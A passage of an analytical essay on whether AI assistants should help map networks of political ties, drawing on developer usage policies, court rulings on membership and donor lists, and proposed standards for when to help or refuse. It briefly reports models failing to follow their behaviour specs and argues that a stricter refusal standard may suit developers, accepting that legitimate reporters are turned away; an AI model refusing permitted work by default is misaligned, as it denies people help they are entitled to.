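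In *Updating our Usage Policy* (2024), Anthropic merged its rules for businesses and consumers into one set and wrote that it had "always prohibited" gathering such information on an individual or group. It also banned analyzing biometric data to infer characteristics such as race or religious beliefs. The announcement included no matching rule about inferring beliefs from a person's ties.

Anthropic's more recent guidance, *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* (March 16, 2026), prohibits using AI agents to track "individuals' online activities" without notification or consent. It also prohibits compiling personal information into profiles based on people's protected attributes, sensitive characteristics or personal circumstances. Neither rule mentions groups or ties between people, and neither exempts public information.

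A third rule prohibits mass surveillance across several websites or platforms in order to contact people or take "any form of targeted actions". Someone who mapped a movement from a single platform and only handed over the result could argue that this rule didn't apply. The profiling rule would probably still cover a map that recorded each person's politics. Anthropic calls its examples non-exhaustive, so mapping networks isn't permitted just because the examples don't mention it.

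Ada might also break these rules if she used an agent to compile the public traces of everyone near the Lantern Assembly, because she would be collecting information about people's politics without asking them. The guidance contains no exception for a group that maps itself for protection, or for a scholar or journalist. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) relaxed a broad ban on campaign and lobbying content after users complained that the ban limited policy research and political writing, but it kept the restrictions on surveillance, tracking and profiling.

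Another of Anthropic's rules depends more on whether information is public. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy*, a page from a service that tracks companies' terms, quotes a clause last updated in April 2026 about unauthorized access to private information such as "non-public contact details". Public follows and donor lists fall outside that clause but may still fall under the rules on tracking and profiling.

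OpenAI's policy in 2025 restricted the "unauthorized monitoring of individuals", as quoted in Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump’s America*. If a law or a court order counts as authorisation, the phrase would allow surveillance by many of the governments most likely to want a map of their opponents.

| Rule | Whom or what it names | Is public information exempt? | What makes the use acceptable or not |
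|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, rule for businesses, 2023 | An individual or group | No exemption given | Whether the aim is to track, target or report on identity |
| Anthropic, tracking by agents, 2026 | Individuals | No exemption given | Notification or consent |
| Anthropic, mass surveillance by agents, 2026 | No particular unit | No exemption given | Whether messages or targeted actions follow |
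| Anthropic's clause on private information, 2026 | Kinds of information | Outside the clause | Permission |
| OpenAI, 2025, as quoted by Gizmodo | Individuals | Not addressed in the phrase | Authorisation |

Of the five rules, only the one from 2023 mentions groups, and none mentions ties between people. Purpose matters in two of them, but an assistant can rarely check it. Consent is no easier to establish for a network map, because a person who agrees to appear on it can't agree on behalf of her contacts.

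According to ConductAtlas' *anthropic api usage policy*, Anthropic's policy prohibits some uses for everyone and adds requirements for high-risk uses and for particular products, including agents. Anthropic's safeguards team may warn, limit or suspend users it suspects of breaking the rules.

Chinese developers work under different rules. Liu and colleagues explain that China requires providers of generative AI to restrict content that threatens state power, national unity or social stability. Those requirements protect the state from its critics, so a model could satisfy them while helping to map a protest movement.

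Developers also publish longer statements of how their models should behave, which Hall calls constitutions, principles and model specs. Hall concludes from the coding tests that models often violate these statements, largely because they fail to recognise what they are helping to build. In such cases, a clearer rule about networks would help little unless the model also recognised that it was mapping dissidents.

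### The dispute over domestic surveillance

In September 2025, the news site Semafor reported that Anthropic's rules were frustrating American law enforcement agencies, including the FBI, the Secret Service, and Immigration and Customs Enforcement. According to Gizmodo's account of the report, the rules restricted domestic surveillance and had fewer exceptions than competitors' policies. They prohibited, among other things, tracking a person's physical location, emotional state, or communication without consent.

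An administration official complained to Semafor that Anthropic was making a moral judgement about how law enforcement agencies work. But the company had offered federal agencies access to Claude for $1, and a source familiar with the matter said agencies were using the model for national security work, including cybersecurity. Gizmodo suggested that Anthropic was protecting itself legally as well as taking an ethical position, because American law enforcement has conducted surveillance without warrants before.

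The argument spread to the military in early 2026. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set limits on the use of the company's models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Hall quotes him as saying, "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me". Pete Hegseth, head of the Department of War, called the company's position an attempt to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

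Both sides have a serious argument. Voters can remove a government and courts can overrule it, but neither has the same control over a software company's terms of service. Hall also points out that a request to "optimize citizen engagement scoring" could describe either ordinary administration or repression, and a model usually lacks the information to tell which. However, laws and courts often act after the harm, while a company's refusal takes effect before anyone has drawn up a list. In the student protesters' case, the ruling against the government came about six months after the arrests began.

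OpenAI agreed in February 2026 to supply models to the Department of War for classified work. According to Hussain, that agreement also prohibits mass domestic surveillance, and relies on contract terms and on keeping the models in the cloud, where OpenAI presumably keeps some control over them. Formally, then, OpenAI and Anthropic had both objected to mass domestic surveillance. The March 2026 version of Anthropic's guidance for agents also prohibits mass surveillance and tracking individuals.

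A limit on "mass domestic surveillance" might still permit most of the maps described so far. Homeland Security Investigations reviewed about 5,000 names in its search for student protesters. That is a lot of people for one investigation, but an agency could call it targeted because it is a tiny share of the population. An agency could also call a map targeted if it started with a single organiser and went two hops out, even if the second hop reached thousands of people. And the limit would not stop an American agency from mapping exiles in Berlin or Vancouver, because it covers only domestic surveillance.

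## Whether a map of ties should be treated differently from a profile of one person

Most of AI developers' published rules concern individuals, which leaves open whether an assistant should be warier of a map of ties than of a profile of one person. American judges have dealt with a related question since the 1950s, when Alabama demanded a civil rights group's membership list. Their rulings bind governments, not AI companies, but the judges had to work out two things that an assistant must also work out: what harm comes from listing a group's members, and which names an official might fairly ask for.

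### Lists of members and donors

In 1956 Alabama's attorney general sued to expel the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, from the state for not registering as an out-of-state corporation. A court ordered the group to hand over its records, including the names and addresses of its Alabama members. It produced nearly everything except the names of its ordinary members, and the court fined it $100,000.

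The U.S. Supreme Court overturned the fine in NAACP v. Alabama (1958). Members whose names were revealed earlier had lost jobs and faced threats of violence, so the justices thought disclosure would probably make people leave the group or not join. Alabama objected that hostile citizens, not the state, would cause any harm. The court replied that private pressure could take hold only after the state had forced the NAACP to disclose the names.

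The NAACP had already given Alabama the names of its directors and officers, the number of its members and the amount of their dues. The court saw no constitutional problem with the state having this information. Alabama wanted the remaining names to establish whether the group did business in the state, but the group had admitted operating there, so the names would have added little.

In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court struck down a California rule that made charities report their largest donors, generally people who had given more than $5,000 in a year. The court held that such a demand must serve an important interest and be narrowly tailored to it. The justices accepted that catching fraudulent charities was an important interest. But about 60,000 charities renewed their registrations each year, and the trial judge had not found a single concrete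 case where collecting the donor forms in advance had helped an investigation.

California had promised to keep the forms confidential, but during the lawsuit the foundation found nearly 2,000 of them on the attorney general's public website. One of its expert witnesses could open hundreds of thousands of confidential documents by changing a digit in a web address. A map of the Lantern Assembly could leak in the same way, even if a scholar or an organiser had made it with good intentions.

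Three justices dissented. Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued that groups should have to show objective harm from disclosure, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta*. She also noted that donors' names appear on the websites and walls of organisations they support, as the ABA Journal's *Donor disclosure requirement violates First Amendment rights of association, SCOTUS rules* reports. Her objection is also relevant to rules about maps of ties, because a rule that ignored the actual danger would protect a museum's patrons as closely as a banned party's members.

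The most recent case began in 2023, when New Jersey's attorney general, Matthew Platkin, demanded donor records from First Choice, a religious group that runs anti-abortion pregnancy centres. The subpoena covered the names, phone numbers, addresses and employers of everyone who had donated by any means other than one web page. According to the law blog Religion Clause (2026), the state wanted to ask a sample of donors whether they had wrongly believed the centres provided abortions.

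In April 2026, the Supreme Court ruled unanimously for First Choice in First Choice v. Davenport, which was called First Choice v. Platkin until New Jersey's attorney general changed. DLA Piper's *Supreme Court rules for First Choice in landmark donor privacy decision* (2026) explains that, in the justices' view, an official's demand for donors' names deters people as soon as it is made, even if no court ever enforces it. The ruling allows First Choice to challenge the subpoena in federal court but doesn't settle whether the subpoena was lawful.

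Mother Jones' *Supreme Court Just Made It Harder to Investigate Anti-Abortion Crisis Pregnancy Centers* (2026) quotes the court's view that such demands can deter people even when only government officials would see the names. By that reasoning, a police map of the Lantern Assembly could deter Greta from signing another petition even if only the police saw it. The American Civil Liberties Union supports abortion rights but backed First Choice on this issue, according to WHYY's *Supreme Court sides with N.J. anti-abortion center raising 1st Amendment fears*.

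A defender of mapping could answer that Alabama, California and New Jersey used legal force to get names a group was keeping private, whereas reading the Assembly's public page forces nobody to do anything. The Supreme Court has been much less sympathetic to people who object only to being watched. In Laird v. Tatum (1972), it rejected a challenge to the US Army's monitoring of lawful political activity because the plaintiffs claimed only that the monitoring deterred them, not that it had caused them any specific harm.

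American law also protects a person's ties when they appear in a profile. In Shelton v. Tucker (1960), which the Bonta opinion relies on, the Supreme Court struck down an Arkansas law that made every teacher list all the organisations they belonged to or gave money to. Each list concerned one person, and the court objected that it covered "every conceivable kind of associational tie". These rulings are a good reason to be careful with anybody's associations, but a weaker reason to treat a map more strictly than a profile that lists them.

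### Surveillance that needs no list

Strandburg (2008), in *Freedom of Association in a Networked World*, extended the argument to governments that work out a group's membership themselves. She focused on officials who map networks from records of who called whom and when, without hearing the calls. She found that search laws only weakly limited this practice, and argued that freedom of association should govern it.

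Her argument suits loose movements particularly well. In a book chapter, *Surveillance of Emergent Associations* (2008), she considers how to protect groups that lack the structure of a traditional association. Alabama demanded a list that the NAACP had made and could refuse to hand over. The Lantern Assembly has no list, so a police map might be the first list of its members, and nobody in the movement would get a chance to refuse.

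Swire (2012) argues that because people use social networks to associate, a rule of this kind that limits what they can share there may violate the same freedom that Strandburg wants to protect. In a paper for the Center for American Progress, he adds that supporters of privacy and supporters of freedom of association each need to take account of the other right. If an assistant refused every question about who knows whom, Ada couldn't use it to work out which supporters might bring their friends to a march.

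Bambauer (2014) goes further in *Is Data Speech?*, arguing that collecting data is a form of speech. If she is right, an American law against private map-making would be hard to defend in court. That would restrict legislators more than developers, because a company can decline to draw a map without banning others from drawing it.

### People who never chose to appear

A map includes people who had no say in it. *Privacy Dependencies* (Barocas and Levy, 2020) describes three ways one person's privacy depends on other people. An observer can learn about someone from her relationships, her similarity to other people, or her differences from them. In the Lantern Assembly, Ada's family photographs could expose Hana, and Elif could look like a member because she resembles Carla. If everyone else in a small office had praised the mayor online, one colleague's silence might suggest that she opposed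 him.

Consent therefore works badly as a safeguard. American law typically treats privacy as belonging to separate individuals even when it depends on several people, according to a discussion of Barocas and Levy's article on Jotwell, a journal of legal reviews.

Consent is a problem for profiles too, since a thorough profile of Ada would mention Hana. But Hana couldn't reasonably have a veto over everything that might expose her, because Ada would then need permission to say publicly that she runs the Assembly. A map differs from a profile largely in how many people it affects. A profile of Ada might name one or two relatives, while a map that goes one hop from her names nine people.

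*A Relational Theory of Data Governance* (Viljoen, 2021) argues that data collection also does harm when it creates or deepens inequality between groups. A list of dissidents held by the officials they oppose is one example. Viljoen proposes that democratic institutions govern data, instead of leaving individuals to defend their own rights. That is a sensible aim in a working democracy but of little use in the Assembly's city, where the government has just cancelled an election. Her account also doesn't support a rule against all maps of ties, since a map of a ruler's business partners could help the public hold him to account.

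### Public facts in a new place

The simplest argument against treating a map of ties differently is that an assistant reveals nothing by compiling facts that anybody can look up. Courts have often accepted a similar argument. *No Privacy in Public = No Privacy for the Precarious* (Skinner-Thompson, 2020) describes a widespread view, in law and outside it, that people lose much of their right to privacy once they go out in public or share information with others.

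One reply draws on the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity. She argues that people share information under the norms of a particular setting, and that moving it to a setting with different norms can wrong them even if it was never secret. Greta signed at a market stall so the city would count one more voter who wanted an election. She did not expect the police to compare her signature with a list of people photographed at a march.

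American donors have had a similar experience. Smith's essay on the ruling in *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta*, which shares the case's name, describes how a group called Accountable America used public campaign finance reports in 2008 to write to nearly 10,000 conservative donors and threaten to publish their names if they kept giving. Smith quotes a New York Times report that the group was "hoping to create a chilling effect that will dry up contributions". Every name was already public, but the donors had disclosed their gifts under a law meant to show voters who pays for campaigns.

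The weakness of Nissenbaum's approach is that people disagree about a setting's norms. A petition is meant partly to show strength, so a signer might want as many people as possible to see her name. In Doe v. Reed (2010), the Supreme Court accepted that a state could generally disclose the names on referendum petitions, in part because this helps expose fraud. The Bonta opinion stresses that the justices reached this result only after finding the proposed alternatives inadequate. Publicity can therefore be part of a setting's norms, but using the names to intimidate signers would still break those norms.

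### Inferences as sensitive data

European law comes closer to addressing the inferences that a map depends on. In case C-184/20, the Court of Justice of the European Union (2022) examined a Lithuanian law that required officials to publish parts of the declarations of interests made by heads of publicly funded bodies. The declarations could include a partner's name, from which a reader might infer a person's sexual orientation.

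The court held that sensitive data include facts someone can learn by "deduction or cross-referencing", according to Mondaq's *CJEU scope of special category personal data*. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, also treats political opinions as sensitive, and deBandt's *The Court of Justice of the EU interprets the notion of special* confirms that the ruling covers data that indirectly disclose them. In the Lithuanian case, one tie was enough to reveal a private fact. A table that uses follows and photographs to predict who opposes the city government would probably count as sensitive data too.

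The Lithuanian commission argued that it lacked the staff to check every declaration and therefore needed public scrutiny. The court rejected this argument, much as the American justices rejected administrative convenience as a reason for California's rule. Stevens & Bolton's *The CJEU* explains that open publication online was not a necessary or proportionate way to fight corruption in this case.

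The ruling strongly supports caution about inferring politics, whether of one person or a thousand, but it doesn't show that a map is worse than a profile. The GDPR also has exceptions, including one for data that people have manifestly made public themselves. That exception might cover Greta's signature but not a photograph in which a stranger tagged Hana. It is less clear whether it would cover an opinion inferred from the signature.

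### The case for a single standard

A profile can endanger its subject more than a map endangers anyone on it, but the map can still lead to more attacks in total. If someone is in hiding, a file with his address and daily routine may get him killed, while his enemies may learn nothing new from a network diagram that includes him. Suppose that a profile raises one person's risk of serious attack by 5 percentage points, and a map raises the risk for each of 200 people by 0.1 percentage points. The profile's subject faces 50 times as much added danger as anyone on the map, but the expected number of attacks rises by 0.2 with the map and by only 0.05 with the profile.

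With these invented figures, the map does more total harm once it includes more than 50 people. Someone who cares most about the worst-off person will still worry more about the profile. A mapper often makes both, because a map shows which people are worth profiling.

A special rule for maps would also be easy to get around. Each row of the Assembly's table is a small profile, and anyone with all twelve rows can work out every tie between the people in them. If an assistant refused to draw the map but described each person's groups on request, the asker could rebuild it with twelve questions. This works only for people the asker can already name, but each profile that lists associates supplies new names. A rule for maps would have to cover those profiles too.

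A rule strict enough to stop the police from mapping a movement might also prohibit a sociologist's study of a refugee movement, a reporter's chart of who finances a militia, or Healy's work on Paul Revere. Researchers and investigators map terrorist networks to understand how they form and to prevent attacks, and movements need to know what outsiders can learn about them. Much of this work doesn't require the names of living private people, so a careful rule could allow it. Journalism and the investigation of violence are harder cases because identifying people is often their purpose.

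Refusing to map these ties may change little for a determined state, which has phone records, informers and models it runs itself. But a refusal could end the project for an employer, a rival group of exiles or a small police department, any of which may have no analysts to spare.

### Three standards

The arguments so far suggest three different rules for an assistant.

Under **a single standard**, an assistant applies the same test to each person on a map that it already applies to a profile. Suppose the test allows a profile of somebody's public work but forbids compiling a private person's politics without her agreement. The assistant could then draw a map if it would be willing to profile everyone on it.

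Under a stricter standard, a map counts as a separate danger from individual profiles. The assistant would refuse to map the political ties of named people, even if it would write a profile of each of them, unless everyone on the map had agreed or was dead.

**A role-based standard** depends on whether the people have a public role, how high the map places them on the ladder of claims, and whether the task needs their names. Supreme Court rulings support the first and third parts. In NAACP v. Alabama, the court distinguished officers from ordinary members, and in Bonta it asked whether California needed the names it collected. The second part is a check on what the mapper concludes from the names.

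| Request | Single standard | Stricter standard | Role-based standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links among a party's announced leaders | Help | Refuse without their agreement | Help with links relevant to their role |
| A group checking its own exposure | Refuse if the check covers people who haven't agreed | Refuse for the same reason | Help, but report on traces instead of people |
| An anonymised study of a protest network | Help | Help | Help if the names are hard to restore |
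| Everyone photographed with a named activist | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| The funders of an anonymous critic | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse to find private donors, but help check declared funding |
| Companies tied to a ruling family | Help | Unclear, since ownership may or may not count as a political tie | Help |

### Six requests

Announced leaders have accepted some scrutiny, and voters have good reason to ask which of them sit on the same committees. That reason doesn't extend to their marriages and friendships unless these affect the party's decisions. The role-based standard would leave out a leader's sister who had no post.

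This request also illustrates the best argument for the stricter standard. Suppose forty local organisers have each announced their role in their own town. A profile of any one of them reveals little, so the single standard would allow the map. But the map might show that only two of the forty connect the north of the country with the south, which neither had announced, and that arresting them would split the movement. The role-based standard could also prevent this, but only if the assistant noticed that calling someone a "vital go-between" reveals more than calling them a "local organiser".

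Both of the simpler standards give an odd result when a group wants to check its own exposure. They would stop Ada from finding out what the police can see because she hasn't asked Hana and Kemal, who are among the people she wants to protect. The role-based standard does better because Ada needs to know which traces put people at risk and doesn't need a list of suspected members.

The anonymised study is an easy case if the scholar has removed the names and cannot restore them. Anonymising the data this thoroughly can be difficult, because the combination of groups someone belongs to may identify them as reliably as their name. The stricter standard applies only to named maps, so it would not cover this problem. An assistant could calculate how tightly connected a protest network was while declining to guess who anyone in it might be.

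The request for everyone photographed with an activist fails all three standards. Most people in such photographs have no public role, and answering would record standing next to somebody as a connection. Leaving out their names would defeat the purpose of the request. An assistant that thinks only about the activist might miss this, because the request contains only one name and looks like a request for a profile.

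The anonymous critic is a harder case. Small donors to a dissident could face prison in some countries, and all three standards would protect them. But a government could be paying the critic to pose as an independent voice, and the public has an interest in finding out. The role-based standard would let an assistant check official registers for grants from ministries or companies, but not help unmask private donors. This check would usually miss a secret state payment, which is a real drawback, and a reporter with other evidence of the payment would have to pursue it without the assistant.

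Companies tied to a ruling family are among the best subjects for a map, because the family has power and public registers record who owns and runs the companies. If the stricter standard counts these ties as political, it performs worst here, because it would require the rulers' permission to investigate them. An assistant still has to avoid treating everyone with the same surname as a relative, and it should distinguish a cousin who controls a bank from a driver whose name somebody put on a document.

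Under the role-based standard, a model refuses the most dangerous of these requests and helps with the most useful. But this standard also requires the most judgment, and models have often failed to identify what a piece of software was for. The stricter standard is easier to apply and harder for users to argue their way around. A developer who doubted its model's judgment could reasonably choose the stricter standard and accept that the model would turn away some reporters.

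### When the assistant cannot tell who is asking

An assistant usually can't tell Ada from a security officer who claims to be an organiser, so each request has two possible costs.

| Request | Cost of helping the wrong person | Cost of refusing the right one |
|---|---|---|
| Announced leaders | An opponent learns who holds the party together | A voter or reporter spends longer reading public records |
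| Own exposure | Police get a list of people to question | Organisers leave people exposed whom they could have protected |
| Anonymised study | Somebody restores the names | A scholar abandons or delays useful work |
| Photographed with an activist | Relatives and strangers become suspects | A human rights investigator loses witnesses to a disappearance |
| Anonymous critic | Donors lose their jobs or go to prison | A covert propaganda campaign continues |
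| Ruling family's companies | A powerless relative faces a false accusation | Corruption stays hidden |

Simple arithmetic shows how these costs combine. Let q be the share of people sending a given request who would misuse the answer. Let B be its value to each legitimate asker, and H the harm from each misuse, beyond what that person could have done without the assistant. Helping does more good than harm if (1 − q)B > qH, which is the same as

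q < B ÷ (B + H)

Suppose that a named map of the Assembly does 1 unit of good if an honest organiser gets it and 50 units of harm if the police do. The assistant should then provide it only if fewer than about 2 percent of the people asking would misuse it. If an answer without names does 0.8 units of good when used honestly and 2 units of harm when misused, the limit rises to about 29 percent. By giving a slightly less useful answer, the assistant can help even when it is much less sure who is asking.

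If states have other tools, a refusal prevents less harm, which lowers H but not B. An intelligence service that is refused can turn to its own analysts, while Ada may have nobody else to ask. So for some requests, the fact that determined states have other tools is a reason to help.

Nobody knows the true value of q for any of the six requests, and the formula allows enough small conveniences to outweigh a prison sentence, a trade many people would reject. An assistant can still look for signs of the purpose in the request itself. Somebody who wants home addresses or a ranked list of people to question has revealed more about their purpose than any explanation could. An organiser who already has her group's records and asks which of them to take offline is safer to help.

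### Help without the names

In the Assembly's table, each of the five traces includes exactly one person who appears in no other trace. If the group took its donor list offline, Kemal would disappear from the map, and if it removed the photo tags, Hana would too. An assistant could give Ada a useful answer by telling her that each trace exposes someone who appears nowhere else, without naming or ranking anyone or suggesting who belongs.

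Replacing names with numbers gives limited protection, because an officer who already has the table can change "Ada" to "person 1", ask which number is most central, and then look up the name. The assistant therefore has to consider what it calculates as well as whether the data includes names. A ranking of people is useful to both an organiser and the police, whereas advice about which traces to remove helps the organiser more than the police.

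Totals are safer than lists, provided the group is large. If a donor list were private, someone who learned that it had three names, or two excluding the café's owner, would know that he had donated. Statisticians often withhold small counts for this reason. Doing so for a movement of twelve people would hide nearly all the useful information, but an assistant could safely report how many of a channel's thousands of followers had also signed a petition.

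Students and scholars can often learn a method from sample data. Fischer's table of Boston clubs, for example, is enough to teach the two-mode calculation. Someone could then apply the calculation to living people, but Breiger published it in 1974, so withholding it would protect hardly anyone. A program that gathers names from live accounts and ranks them is a different kind of help, because its user needs no skill.

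An assistant can also advise any movement to ask before tagging people, to hide follower lists where a platform allows it, and to keep donations separate from publicity. An armed group could follow the same advice, but most of it is ordinary privacy guidance, and peaceful groups with no security experience probably gain the most. Following it won't recover information that someone has already copied.

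An assistant could help the investigator searching for a missing activist by sorting the photographs she already has by place and time, and by drafting an appeal for witnesses. People who were with the activist could then decide whether to come forward. This would be slower than identifying everyone in the photographs, and some witnesses would stay silent out of fear.
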